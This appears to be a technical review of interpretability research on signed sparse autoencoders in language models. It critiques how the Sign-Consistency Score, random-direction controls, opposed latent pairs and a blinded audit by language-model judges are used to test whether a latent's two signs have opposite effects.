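Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain the conflict. A lack of capacity is unlikely to be the cause, because a signed SAE can use any set of values that a non-negative one can, so the best signed SAE can't be worse than the best non-negative one of the same size. The problem may instead lie in the encoder. If a feature is one-sided, TopK can ignore a strongly negative score for it, but the same score makes AbsTopK more likely to activate the latent. AbsTopK could then waste some of its k places on a model with many one-sided features, though nobody seems to have tested this.

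AbsTopK gave more repeatable results than TopK in experiments by Nelson and colleagues. They trained each SAE several times from different random starting points and matched the latents across runs. On Pythia-160M, the matched directions had an average cosine of 0.87 for AbsTopK and 0.81 for TopK. An average of 0.87 still leaves some room for a latent's weaker side to hold different features in different runs. Before attributing a pairing of two unrelated features to the language model, one would want to see it in several independently trained SAEs.

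## How the signed test works and what it measures

To test what the two sides of a signed latent do to the output, Wieciech and colleagues summarize the effects of a positive and a negative dose in one number, the Sign-Consistency Score (SCS), which runs from −1 to 1. Every direction scores 1 in a model whose output responds linearly, so a high score is limited evidence about any particular direction.

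### From a latent to a score

The test starts with a latent that takes both positive and negative values often enough to give a usable range of each. The experimenter sets the doses at quantiles of those values. Wieciech and colleagues use seven doses, from the 5th percentile of the negative values (a strongly negative dose) to the 95th percentile of the positive ones. Every dose is therefore within the latent's range in ordinary text, though perhaps not within its range in the text under test.

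They then run the model on 12 held-out contexts in which the latent is active. At the point where the SAE reads the model, they replace the activation x with

x′ = x + (a* − a)d

where a is the latent's current value, a* is the dose and d is the latent's direction. Because the edit starts from the original activation and not from the SAE's reconstruction, it leaves in place everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. It doesn't isolate the latent completely, since other latents' directions may overlap with d. If another direction has a cosine of 0.2 with d, an edit of −7d also moves the activation by −1.4 along that direction.

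The model runs its remaining layers and produces a log-probability for every token in its vocabulary. Subtracting the log-probabilities of a reference run gives a list of shifts, one per token. Let s⁺ be the list for the most positive dose and s⁻ the list for the most negative one. Then

SCS = −corr(s⁺, s⁻)

where corr is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation over the vocabulary. The minus sign makes opposite shifts score above zero.

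The five doses in between don't enter the score. They help show whether the effect grows steadily with the dose, which Wieciech and colleagues measure with Kendall's τ. τ is the share of dose pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Seven doses make 21 pairs, so one pair in the wrong order lowers τ from 1 to about 0.90.

### The odd and even parts of a response

Any two lists of shifts can be split into a part that reverses when the push reverses and a part that stays the same:

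o = (s⁺ − s⁻)/2  (the odd part)

e = (s⁺ + s⁻)/2  (the even part)

so that s⁺ = o + e and s⁻ = −o + e. For example, if a token's log-probability rises by 5 under the positive dose and falls by 1 under the negative dose, its odd part is 3 and its even part is 2.

The SCS follows from the variances of these two parts over the vocabulary. The covariance of s⁺ and s⁻ is var e − var o. The variance of s⁺ is var o + var e + 2cov(o, e), and the variance of s⁻ is the same with a minus sign before the last term. Putting these into the formula for a correlation gives

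SCS = (var o − var e) / √[(var o + var e)² − 4 cov(o, e)²]

The score is therefore positive when the odd part varies more over the vocabulary than the even part. If the two steps are equal and the two parts don't covary, the score is the odd share of the variance minus the even share. In that case, a score of 0.83, the average Wieciech and colleagues report for their signed latents, means that about 91.5% of the variance is odd and 8.5% is even.

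Covariance makes the denominator smaller, which pushes the score further from zero, so the true even share is at least 8.5%. The simplest way this can happen is through unequal steps. Suppose the response is linear, and the edits move the latent 1 unit up and 3 units down. If r is the list of shifts for one unit, the two shifts are r and −3r, the odd part is 2r and the even part is −r. The even part then accounts for a fifth of the variance, but the score is still exactly 1.

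### Why every direction scores 1 in a linear model

A language model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a normalising term, which is the same for every token. Adding or subtracting a constant across a whole list doesn't change its correlation with another list, so the normalising term has no effect on the SCS.

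If the model responds linearly, pushing up and pushing down have opposite effects on every token, in the same proportions, as in the earlier example of cities and semicolons. The correlation is then −1 and the SCS is 1, even if one push is larger than the other. The only exception is a direction that changes every logit equally, for which the correlation is undefined.

For example, in a vocabulary of three equally likely tokens, a positive push could change the logits by +2, −2 and 0, and a negative push would change them by −2, +2 and 0.

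| First labelling | Second labelling | Log-probability shift, positive push | Log-probability shift, negative push |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | Paris | +0.96 | −3.04 |
| cold | semicolon | −3.04 | +0.96 |
| the | the | −1.04 | −1.04 |

The word "the" becomes less likely under both pushes, because each push makes one of the other tokens much more likely. Subtracting each column's mean of −1.04 removes this drop and leaves (+2, −2, 0) and (−2, +2, 0). The SCS is 1 under both labellings because the calculation doesn't use the labels.

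*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified language model in which this linearity holds exactly. The model multiplies an internal vector h by a matrix W to get its logits, so adding αv to h changes the logits by αWv. Every direction in this model, including random ones, therefore has a score of 1 at every dose. So a high score in a real model is surprising only if a comparable push along some other direction would have scored lower.

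Their analysis also shows that the same linear response can look different when measured in other ways. As the dose grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. For example, suppose the logits of "the", "happy" and "joyful" start at 0, −1 and −4, and rise by 0, 1 and 2 per unit of dose. The probability of "happy" is 27% at a dose of 0, 58% at a dose of 2, and 27% again at a dose of 4, by which point "joyful" has overtaken it. An experimenter who compared only doses of 0 and 4 would conclude that steering has no effect on "happy".

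The model's average loss, meaning its error in predicting real text, is another such measure. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that for small pushes on a perfectly trained model, the change in loss is proportional to the square of the dose, because the loss is already at its minimum and a push either way raises it. They also found a U-shaped loss curve around zero in real language models, measured over a million tokens of web text. Steering both ways can therefore make a model worse at prediction even when the two pushes have exactly opposite effects on its logits.

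### The choice of baseline

The definition of the SCS doesn't specify the reference run. The natural candidates are the unedited run and a run with the latent set to zero, and switching between them can change the score from −1 to 1.

Suppose the output responds linearly, shifting by r for each unit of change in the latent. The latent is at 6 in some text, and the two doses set it to +4 and −4, lowering it by 2 and 10 units. Relative to the unedited run, the shifts are −2r and −10r, which are perfectly correlated, so the SCS is −1. Relative to the run with the latent at zero, the same two edited runs have shifts of +4r and −4r, so the SCS is +1.

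The odd part is half the difference between the two edited runs, so the baseline cancels out. In this example, it is 4r with either baseline. The even part is −6r with the first baseline and zero with the second. An "even" response may therefore come from the choice of baseline rather than from how the model responds.

For a linear response, the score is 1 if the latent's baseline value lies between the two doses and −1 if it lies outside them. Extreme doses make the second case uncommon. With the quantiles Wieciech and colleagues use, about 1 in 20 active values lies outside the two doses. But if 12 contexts are drawn at random from those where the latent is active, there is a 46% chance that at least one has such a value.

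The effect on the result depends on how the experimenter combines contexts. If the experimenter scores each context and then averages the scores, a single context with a score of −1 lowers the average from 1 to 0.83. A perfectly linear model can therefore get the same score as a model with 8.5% even variance. If the experimenter averages the shifts first and computes a single score from them, that one context hardly matters.

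Using the unedited run as the baseline compares each edit with what the model really does, but the two steps away from it are nearly always unequal and differ from text to text. Using zero as the baseline makes the steps equal to the doses in every text, but setting a strongly active latent to zero is itself a large edit. Either baseline is defensible if the experimenter states which one the shifts are measured from and how the contexts were combined.

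### Unequal strength and unlikely tokens

The SCS doesn't measure the relative strength of the two sides, because multiplying one of the lists by a positive number doesn't change their correlation. If a positive dose changes three logits by (+2, −2, 0) and a negative dose changes them by (−0.02, +0.02, 0), the score is 1, even though the negative dose has only a hundredth of the effect. A one-sided feature can therefore score as highly as one the model uses in both directions.

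One remedy is to report the sizes of the two shifts next to the score. Another is to divide by the average of their variances instead of the geometric mean used in a correlation. The score then equals the odd share of the variance minus the even share, with no covariance term, and is 0.02 in this example. Unequal steps also lower this score, so one would first have to make the steps equal or divide each shift by the size of its step.

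The correlation also gives every token the same weight, however unlikely the token is. A vocabulary may contain 50,000 tokens, of which only a few dozen are plausible at a given point in a text. Suppose that ten tokens hold nearly all the probability, and that both doses raise the logits of five of them by 3 and lower those of the other five by 3. Suppose the remaining 49,990 tokens respond in a perfectly odd way, with half moving by +1 under the first dose and −1 under the second, and half doing the reverse. The SCS is then 0.996, even though each of the ten likely tokens moved the same way under both doses.

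This may be the more serious of the two problems, because a model's text depends on the likely tokens. Weighting each token by its probability in the reference run would address it, as would scoring only the most likely tokens. Comparing the weighted and unweighted scores would show how much of a high score comes from tokens the model was very unlikely to produce.

### How nonlinearity breaks the symmetry

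The slope alone describes the response only to small pushes. For larger ones, one can add a term for curvature, so that a push of size δ shifts each token's logit by roughly

shift = gδ + ½kδ²

where g is the slope and k is the curvature. Reversing the push leaves the second term unchanged, so the first term is odd and the second even, and the ratio of even to odd variance grows with the square of the dose.

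If the ratio is 0.01 at some dose, the two steps are equal, and the parts don't covary, the SCS is 0.98. It falls to 0.92 at twice that dose, 0.72 at four times, and zero at ten times. The score depends heavily on the dose, so two directions are only comparable at doses of similar size. This is also a good reason to compute the SCS for several pairs of doses instead of only the most extreme pair.

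But a high SCS is not evidence that the response is linear, because a nonlinear response can also be perfectly odd. If each logit changed with the cube of the dose, equal steps in opposite directions would still give a score of 1. This is another reason to look at the doses in between.

#### Steering against a floor

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) encountered the sharpest kind of nonlinearity, a floor, while auditing SAE latents in a toy model whose output passes through a ReLU. To test whether a latent represented a given feature, Bal set the latent to a fixed value on inputs where the feature was absent and measured how much the feature's output rose.

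The first version of the code always pushed the latent in the positive direction. But Bal matched latents to features by the absolute value of their cosine, so a latent could point away from its feature. In one check, the main weight linking the two was −0.82, so the positive push lowered the feature's output. Because the feature was already absent, the ReLU clipped the result to zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0.0. The error showed up in a test immediately, and Bal made the sign a required input to the steering function. Bal also kept the case as a permanent test, which passes only if the wrong sign gives exactly zero and the right sign gives a positive effect.

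An experimenter who steered in only one direction could easily have read that zero as evidence that the latent does nothing. Steering in both directions would have revealed the effect, but the SCS would not have summarised it well, because the correlation is undefined when one of the two lists contains only zeros.

A floor on the outputs can also make the SCS miss real opposition. Bal's toy model had 32 features, two of which lay in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.9998. Suppose both features are absent and we push along the line they share. Because outputs cannot fall below zero, an ideal positive push raises only the first feature and an ideal negative push raises only the second. Over 32 outputs, the correlation between the two lists of changes is −1/31, so the SCS is only 0.03.

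A language model's logits have no such lower bound. But many units in its MLP layers largely block negative inputs, so pushing in one direction may activate units that pushing in the opposite direction does not.

#### Very large doses

Normalisation is another source of nonlinearity. Transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, rescale the activation to a standard size before computing logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as the dose grows, the added direction outweighs the rest of the activation, and the logits approach fixed values that don't depend on the prompt.

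Let u be the list of logits at a very large positive dose. Apart from a constant offset in some models, a very large negative dose gives −u. If the original logits were y, the two shifts are u − y and −u − y, so the odd part is u and the even part is −y. In this limit, the even part reflects only the removal of the original prediction, which happens at both doses.

The score then depends on which list varies more over the vocabulary. If u and y are uncorrelated, the SCS is −0.6 when u has half the spread of y and +0.6 when it has twice the spread. A direction with little connection to the vocabulary should therefore score below zero at very large doses. That fits the negative scores that Wieciech and colleagues found for random directions, though their doses may have been much smaller.

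#### Fitting a line through several doses

Steering studies often fit a line through results from several doses. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and takes the slope of the fitted line as the score. When the doses are symmetric around zero, an even response, which is the same at opposite doses, does not affect this slope.

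A fitted slope can suggest that steering works in both directions when it doesn't. If a multiplier m changes the outcome by m + m², the fitted slope is 1, but a multiplier of −1 does not change the outcome and −1.5 raises it by 0.75. The line explains only 57% of the variance, so reporting how well it fits, along with the slope, would reveal this. The same study also counts the individual samples that steering moves the wrong way, which an average slope can hide.

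For some directions, the response is nearly linear over a range of doses, but this has to be checked for each direction. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), a straight line explained more than 97% of the variance for three of five moral concepts in one Llama model.

### How models respond along feature and random directions

If the response to a push were equally linear in every direction, the SCS could not distinguish a latent from a random direction. Perturbation studies suggest that the response varies by direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated activations in an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping their length constant, and measured how far the activations in the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations had almost no effect, a pattern known as an activation plateau.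 Beyond some angle, the effect grew quickly.

They then asked whether mixing two directions made the plateau harder to leave. If a model responds only to the overall size of a push, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions should leave the plateau at the same angle as either one alone. If the model is specially sensitive to the individual directions, the mixture needs a larger angle. The researchers expressed this with an exponent p, which is 2 in the first case and larger in the second. Their formula implies that the sine of the angle for such a mixture is larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

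| Type of direction in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between matched prompts, such as "he" and "she" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6% |
| Frequently active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4% |
| Directions chosen for their large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3% |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 1% |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 1% |

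The result for matched prompts held in six models and across many changes to the method, so it is probably real, but it is small, since a mixture needs only about 6% more push. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret it as a sign of error correction, in which the model suppresses noise but still responds to its own features. They acknowledge that plateaus might have other causes. They also mention preliminary searches that found directions with a high p that didn't otherwise behave like features.

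These experiments can't show whether the two sides of a direction have opposite effects, because they measured a distance, which has no sign, and the mixtures covered only one side of each direction. But plateaus complicate the signed test. A small push may produce shifts close to zero, and because correlation ignores size, the SCS will still return a number for them. The same dose may also take one direction well beyond its plateau and leave another inside it.

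Random directions of equal norm are still the obvious control for the SCS, since they show what a push of that length does in general. Each random push should be as long as the edit it replaces, because the two edits usually differ in length. But pushes of equal length can have unequal effects. By one measure of the change in output, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that the most responsive directions were about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. If a latent scores 0.9 and a random direction scores −0.4, part of the gap may reflect how strongly each direction affects the output rather than how the model uses the direction's two sides. A stricter control would also scale the random pushes until they changed the prediction as much as the latent does.

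The choice of random direction also matters. Earlier work had found that SAE reconstruction errors change a model's predictions by an abnormal amount. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that the effect no longer looked abnormal when compared with a better random baseline. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that GPT-2 responds earlier to a push towards a real activation than to one towards a random point, even when the random points come from a distribution fitted to the model's activations.

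Differences between the model's activations on unrelated real texts avoid some of this trouble, because they vary in the same ways as the activations themselves but don't isolate any one concept. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim consider them their most demanding control. In a signed test, one would add such a difference with both signs, from the same baseline and at the same lengths as the latent's edits.

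## The experiment on signed latents and its controls

The main evidence that the two sides of a signed latent have opposite effects comes from one experiment, which Wieciech and colleagues ran after submitting their paper. They pushed 146 latents of the Sign-Aware Gated SAE in both directions and found an average SCS of 0.83. Random directions and pairs of nearly opposite non-negative latents scored below zero. The high score for signed latents is fairly convincing, but the comparison with pairs is much less so, because an exactly opposite pair would have to score the same as a signed latent on the same axis.

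### Which latents they tested

The experiment used a middle layer of each model, layer 8 of 16 in Pythia-1B and layer 18 of 36 in SmolLM3-3B. In each layer, Wieciech and colleagues took activations from the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream, six sites in total. The latents came from the 16,384-latent SAEs described earlier, one for each site. The training data were web pages cut into sequences of 128 tokens.

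They drew 25 latents per site from those that were active on both sides. To choose them, they grouped the latents by how evenly their activity was split between the two signs, how often they were active and how well calibrated their values were, then sampled across the groups. They fixed the random seed before looking at any texts, so they couldn't have picked latents that looked promising. They evaluated 146 of the 150 latents and don't explain what happened to the other four, but even if all four had scored −1, the average would still be 0.78.

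The restriction to two-sided latents matters more. The experiment doesn't cover one-sided latents, and the share of two-sided latents varies so much between sites that a sample of 25 represents about 12,600 latents at SmolLM3-3B's MLP output but only 1,300 in its residual stream.

The experiment tested each latent at seven doses in each of 12 held-out texts, for a total of about 12,000 edited runs. The paper doesn't report in how many of the 12 texts each latent was positive. If a latent was positive in 11 of them, nearly all its negative doses forced it to a sign it didn't have in that text.

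### Scores at the six sites

The table shows the average score at each site. The third column gives the odd part's share of the variance, assuming equal steps and no covariance between the odd and even parts.

| Site | Mean SCS | Odd share of variance | Latents active on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP output | 0.97 | 98.5% | 28% |
| Pythia-1B, attention output | 0.92 | 96% | 14% |
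| Pythia-1B, residual stream | 0.96 | 98% | 48% |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP output | 0.80 | 90% | 77% |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention output | 0.52 | 76% | 32% |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | 0.80 | 90% | 8% |

All six averages are well above zero, so the two sides of these latents usually have opposite effects. The scores are clearly lower in SmolLM3-3B than in Pythia-1B. An edit in SmolLM3-3B passes through 18 further layers, compared with 8 in Pythia-1B, which leaves more room for nonlinear responses. But the models also differ in size and training data, and Wieciech and colleagues tuned the SAEs' initial thresholds separately for each site, so two models aren't enough to identify the cause.

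They report no confidence intervals or spread for these averages, which makes the 0.52 hard to interpret. It could mean that most latents at that site have a moderately odd response, or that 19 latents score 0.9 and six score −0.7. In the second case, most of them work as well as those in Pythia-1B and a minority don't work at all.

Kendall's τ, which measures how consistently the output moves in one direction as the dose increases, averaged 0.75 to 0.99 depending on the site. With 21 pairs of doses, a τ of 0.75 means that two or three pairs are in the wrong order.

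This is weaker evidence of a graded response than it seems. Suppose the seven doses were three negative values, zero and three positive values, and the latent acted like a three-position switch, so that the effects of same-sign doses had no consistent order. The 15 pairs that differ in sign or include zero would still be in order and the other six would be in random order, so τ would average 0.71. A site average of 0.99 rules out such a switch, but 0.75 barely does. Wieciech and colleagues also don't state what they ranked. Each dose shifts the whole vocabulary, so they must have reduced the shifts to one number per dose, and some ways of doing this would automatically put the two extreme doses in the right order.

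The edits changed the model's off-target loss only slightly, by a median of about 0.0003 and by less than about 0.0012 in 90% of cases. A change of 0.0012 alters the typical probability of the correct token by about 0.1%. The paper doesn't define "off-target", but the term presumably covers predictions other than the one under test.

This makes it unlikely that the high scores come from edits that broke the model. It also fits a less interesting explanation, that the edits were small enough for the output to change almost linearly. In that case any direction with a measurable effect would score close to 1, so the random directions are an important control.

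### What the random directions rule out

Wieciech and colleagues pushed activations both ways along random directions, using edits of the same length as those for the latents. The scores ranged from −0.35 to −0.49, so the two pushes changed the output in broadly similar ways. They interpret this to mean that both pushes merely degraded the prediction.

The result shows that edits of this length don't all get a high SCS, and that the procedure doesn't always favour positive scores. If the random pushes had a real effect, the result also shows that the model isn't linear over steps of this size, because in a linear model they would have scored 1.

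However, the random pushes may have had almost no effect. Language models often run at low numerical precision, which adds a small rounding error to every log-probability. Both lists of shifts are measured against the same reference run, so they share its rounding error, which makes them look similar.

Suppose the true response is linear and has variance v over the vocabulary, and each of the three runs (two edited and one reference) has an independent rounding error of variance n. Then the covariance between the two lists is n − v, each list has variance v + 2n, and

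SCS = (v − n) / (v + 2n)

A push with no effect (v = 0) therefore scores −0.5. Scores in the reported range of −0.35 to −0.49 would result if v were between about 1% and 22% of n. So a linear model with rounding errors could produce these scores without any degradation.

Wieciech and colleagues stored activations as 16-bit numbers, but they don't state the precision of the intervention runs, so rounding error is only a possibility. Repeating the random pushes at higher precision or reporting the size of the shifts would test it. If the shifts were no larger than rounding errors, the control would show that random directions have weak effects, but not that the two pushes have similar effects.

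Rounding could also have lowered the score at SmolLM3-3B's attention output. Removing the layer's entire attention output raises the model's loss by only 0.037, compared with 8.6 for the residual stream, so one latent there may have very little effect. By the same formula, a perfectly linear latent would score 0.5 if its effect had four times the variance of the rounding error.

Even if the random pushes had a substantial effect, comparing the latents with them would not show whether the latents' directions are special, because differences between real texts, the stricter control described earlier, might score as highly as the latents.

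### AbsTopK latents and a missing control

AbsTopK, a signed design by Zhu and colleagues, selects active latents differently from the Sign-Aware Gated SAE. Wieciech and colleagues trained their own AbsTopK SAEs and tested 30 latents from them, which scored between 0.83 and 0.99. The main result therefore doesn't depend on the details of the Sign-Aware Gated SAE.

All three SmolLM3-3B averages for the Sign-Aware Gated SAE are below the lowest AbsTopK score, although the paper calls the two designs comparable. The gap may arise because AbsTopK latents use the two signs more evenly. By the paper's stricter criterion, 71% to 96% of AbsTopK latents were balanced, depending on the site, compared with 4% to 28% for the Sign-Aware Gated SAE. An unbalanced latent can have one dose much larger than the other, and the larger dose is more likely to go beyond the range where the response is nearly linear.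 The higher AbsTopK scores also suggest that rounding doesn't fully explain the 0.52, provided that the 30 latents included some from that site.

Wieciech and colleagues consider the AbsTopK result consistent with the idea that "signed support", a latent's ability to be active with either sign, produces the high scores. But the directions of both kinds of signed latent, unlike random directions, were also trained to reconstruct real activations. This may be enough for a high score whether or not the latent can be negative.

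A simple control would separate these explanations. It would push the activation both ways along the direction of a single latent from a non-negative SAE, even though that latent never takes negative values. If this latent also scored about 0.9, then a latent would not need to take both signs to get such a score. This is quite possible, since pushing both ways along a one-sided feature's direction can also have opposite effects. Wieciech and colleagues tested non-negative latents, but they report results only for pairs.

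### Whether a pair can do what one latent does

Wieciech and colleagues selected 30 pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions from a Gated SAE, a non-negative design. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) introduced this design in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* to avoid the shrinkage that the usual sparsity penalty causes. Wieciech and colleagues drove the two members of each pair in opposition, and the scores ranged from −0.38 to −0.71. They conclude that "the pair does not implement one axis, while a single signed latent does".

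If two latents have exactly opposite directions, the language model's output can't depend on whether the SAE describes an edit with those two latents or with one signed latent, because the model receives only the activation. Suppose the first latent writes d and the second writes −d. Setting the first to 4 and the second to 0 contributes +4d to the activation, and swapping those values contributes −4d. A signed latent with direction d makes the same contributions when set to +4 and −4.

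The difference in scores must therefore come from something other than the number of latents. The pairs may not have been closely aligned, or the doses and texts may have differed from those used for the signed latents. The pairs also came from a different SAE, so they lay along different axes, and pushing in both directions may work poorly along some of them.

#### How much misalignment would explain

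To see what misalignment can do, let c be the cosine between the two directions d₁ and d₂. Each direction is the sum or difference of two parts:

shared part = (d₁ + d₂)/2, with energy (1 + c)/2

opposed part = (d₁ − d₂)/2, with energy (1 − c)/2

Raising either latent adds the shared part, but raising the first also adds the opposed part, while raising the second subtracts it. If the model responds linearly to the two parts, independently and with equal strength, the SCS is −c, so any pair with a negative cosine would have a positive score.

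The score can be negative only if the output responds much more strongly to the shared part. The last column of the table shows how many times more variance the shared part would have to cause, per unit of energy, to lower the score to −0.5.

| Cosine c | Energy in the shared part | SCS with equal responses | Extra response needed for −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.97 | 1.5% | 0.97 | 197 times |
| −0.9 | 5% | 0.9 | 57 times |
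| −0.7 | 15% | 0.7 | 17 times |
| −0.5 | 25% | 0.5 | 9 times |
| −0.3 | 35% | 0.3 | 6 times |

Misalignment is therefore a plausible explanation for loosely opposed pairs. At a cosine of −0.5, it would require the shared part to have nine times the variance, or three times the effect in ordinary units. For closely opposed pairs, it would require an extreme difference in sensitivity, so doses, texts or nonlinearity would be more likely causes.

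Wieciech and colleagues describe the pairs as "near-antipodal" but don't report their cosines. They selected the pairs by maximum-weight matching, which makes the total opposition across all pairs as large as possible but doesn't guarantee that any pair is close to opposite.

#### Doses, texts and the reference run

The paper also doesn't give the doses for the pairs or state which run it measures the shifts from. Both omissions could matter, because a perfectly linear response scores −1 when the shifts are measured from the unedited run and the pair's position lies outside the two doses.

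This alone would be unlikely to explain the result if the doses were as extreme as those for the signed latents. For a linear model to average between −0.38 and −0.71, the pair's position would have to lie outside the two doses in 69% to 86% of texts. A dose at the 95th percentile would leave only about 5% outside, so the doses would have to be much smaller.

Doses that were too large could also produce negative scores, by pushing the activation so far that both edits mainly damage the prediction. Doses with very little effect would reintroduce the rounding problem. Rounding can't push the score below −0.5 in the calculation above, so it can't fully explain the score of −0.71, but it could explain the scores at the upper end of the range.

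Wieciech and colleagues say their code release includes the per-latent records and run settings. Those files might contain the cosines and doses, but the paper doesn't link to them and no public copy is easy to find. For now, the pair result shows only that these 30 pairs didn't have opposite effects when driven in this way.

A better comparison would, for each pair, push both ways along d₁ alone, then both ways along d₂ alone, and then drive the two latents in opposition, with the same texts and edit lengths throughout. If the single directions scored about 0.9 and the pair scored below zero, the part that d₁ and d₂ share would be responsible. If the single directions also scored below zero, the problem would be the axis itself, and a signed latent on that axis would do no better. The pairs of frequent latents that Sun and colleagues found would be good candidates because many of them are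 almost exactly opposite.

### Scale and replication

The experiment tests one middle layer in each of two small models, which have at most about three billion parameters. Wieciech and colleagues say that other layers, longer texts, larger models and models trained to follow instructions are outside the paper's scope. A later layer might give higher scores just because less nonlinear processing follows the edit, so their averages can't be generalized to a whole model. They also measured only the next-token prediction. Text generation feeds each token back into the model, so two pushes with opposite effects on one prediction may not lead to opposite continuations.

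No independent group appears to have replicated the experiment as of October 2026. The AbsTopK result is the closest thing to a replication, but it comes from the same researchers and uses the same models and scoring method.

A related paper, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), compares the predicted and actual effects of edits along latents' directions. It points out that two response functions can fit the same observed data equally well and still have different slopes in a direction that the data don't cover. This applies to doses that force a latent to a sign it wouldn't have in a given text. Each dose is within the latent's overall range, but the model may never encounter that dose in that text, so its response can't be inferred from the latent's ordinary activity and has to be measured.

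## What blinded judges found when they read both sides

Wieciech and colleagues gave two language-model judges sets of texts on which each side of a latent's direction is active, without saying which sets belonged together. The judges agreed that the two sides were opposites for only 2 of 135 latents. They called the two sides unrelated about as often as they did for sides taken from different latents. By contrast, published examples of such texts and images make opposites look common.

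### Published examples of opposites

Zhu and colleagues open their paper with the man/woman latent described earlier and take it as evidence that one latent can encode two opposed concepts. It probably can, at least on sentences of that kind. But a single latent can't show how common such cases are, because their SAEs had 16 latents for every number in the activation, or about 8,000 latents for the smallest model and 41,000 for the largest.

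A larger set of examples comes from images. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, studied DINOv2, a vision model that splits an image into small patches and computes an activation for each. They trained a non-negative SAE with 32,000 latents and found a small number of antipodal pairs. Many of these pairs appeared to represent opposites, such as left and right, white shirts and black shirts, or vertical and horizontal lines. These pairs suggest that the model sometimes encodes opposed features in opposite directions along the same line.

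The geometry is more convincing because each latent's direction had to be a mixture of real activations. Training therefore couldn't produce a direction that points away from the data. If two such directions are nearly opposite, the model's own activations must extend both ways along that line.

Features may also form opposites more readily in images than in text. Every image patch has a position and a brightness, each of which varies between two extremes, and no patch can be on the left and the right at once. Fel and colleagues found three latents that were active across the whole dataset and tracked whether a patch lay on the left, on the right or at the bottom. The left and right latents fit Dorrell's account, in which a non-negative SAE splits a frequent variable into two latents.

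Vertical and horizontal lines are a less clear case of opposites. They are at right angles, with diagonals in between, and whether they count as opposites depends on the reader. Someone who knows that the two directions are opposite will probably say yes, but someone who believes that the directions are similar might say that both latents respond to straight edges.

### How a reader can find opposites that aren't there

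Selecting the best latents can produce striking examples of opposites even if opposites are rare. The signed SAE at SmolLM3-3B's MLP output has about 12,600 two-sided latents. If only 1.5% of them held real opposites, there would still be about 190, more than enough to fill a paper's figures.

Readers who know that two sets of texts belong to one direction are also more likely to look for a contrast between them. For example, they could describe the earlier imaginary latent, with city names on one side and semicolons on the other, as "content versus form". Most pairs of topics allow some contrast like this, so finding one seems like a discovery unless readers check how easily they could describe a random pair the same way.

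Reading only the strongest examples makes this worse, because they may come from a handful of documents. Latent 22641, which has Parent Revolution on one side and Murdoch's companies on the other, may be an example. Wieciech and colleagues found it among the 64 latents with the largest activations at Pythia-1B's attention output. Another latent from the same site, 14958, responds to criticism of corporate education reform, so the largest activations there may come mainly from a few articles on one subject. The two sides of 22641 would then look related because their examples come from those articles, regardless of what the latent does in other texts.

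Their other two-sided example, latent 26596 in SmolLM3-3B, is positive at the ends of clauses in expository prose and negative in the middle of dialogue or inner monologue. They call this a syntactic contrast, but the two sides differ in both their place in the sentence and the kind of writing, so it isn't clear what the axis would be.

### How the blinded audit worked

The audit used the 150 two-sided latents that Wieciech and colleagues had sampled for the intervention experiment. For each side of each latent, they collected 12 passages, eight with the strongest activations and four chosen at random from all the places where that side was active. Each passage included up to 31 tokens before and after the active token, which they highlighted. They removed the activation values and all labels.

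Two language models then judged the items independently, each with its own random order of items and random swaps of the two sides. Each judge first described each side, then chose one of four labels for the relation between them: coherent opposition, same domain without opposition, unrelated packing, or indeterminate. Asking for descriptions first makes it harder for a judge to tailor them to a relation it has already chosen.

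The audit also included 112 control items:

- 30 random pairings, which joined a side of one latent to a side of another, to show how often unrelated sets of passages look related
- 30 AbsTopK latents and 30 nearly opposite pairs from a Gated SAE, to compare the Sign-Aware Gated SAE with other methods
- 12 "ceiling" items, which split the passages from one side of one latent into two sets, to show how often the judges notice a relation where it should be strongest
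- 10 calibration items with known answers, four of them clear opposites

The random pairings are the most important control because they provide the only baseline for judging whether a rate of "opposition" or "unrelated" is high or low.

### How often the judges saw opposites

| Items | Number | Coherent opposition | Unrelated packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-Aware Gated SAE latents | 150 | 1.5% | 64% |
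| Random pairings | 30 | 0% | 65% |
| AbsTopK latents | 30 | no figure given | 59% |
| Gated SAE pairs | 30 | no figure given | 63% |

The judges reached a consensus on 135 latents and rated 2 of them, or 1.5%, as opposites (95% confidence interval 0% to 4.7%). Even if all 15 remaining latents were opposites, the rate would be 11%. Wieciech and colleagues had preregistered two hypotheses that their latents would do better than random pairings, and the data supported neither (p = 0.70 and 0.55).

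The judges gave about a third of the latents one of the other two labels, "same domain" or "indeterminate". They did the same for about a third of the random pairings, so these labels aren't evidence of a relation either.

The results for the other methods suggest the problem isn't specific to one SAE design. The gap between 59% for AbsTopK and 65% for random pairings is about two items out of 30. The man/woman latent therefore seems unrepresentative of AbsTopK latents, although Zhu and colleagues trained their SAEs on other models and let a larger share of latents be active at once.

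The judges found the Gated SAE pairs no more related than random pairings. These pairs are the closest equivalent in language models to the antipodal pairs in DINOv2, but their cosines are unknown, and pairs with cosines near −1 could still give a different result.

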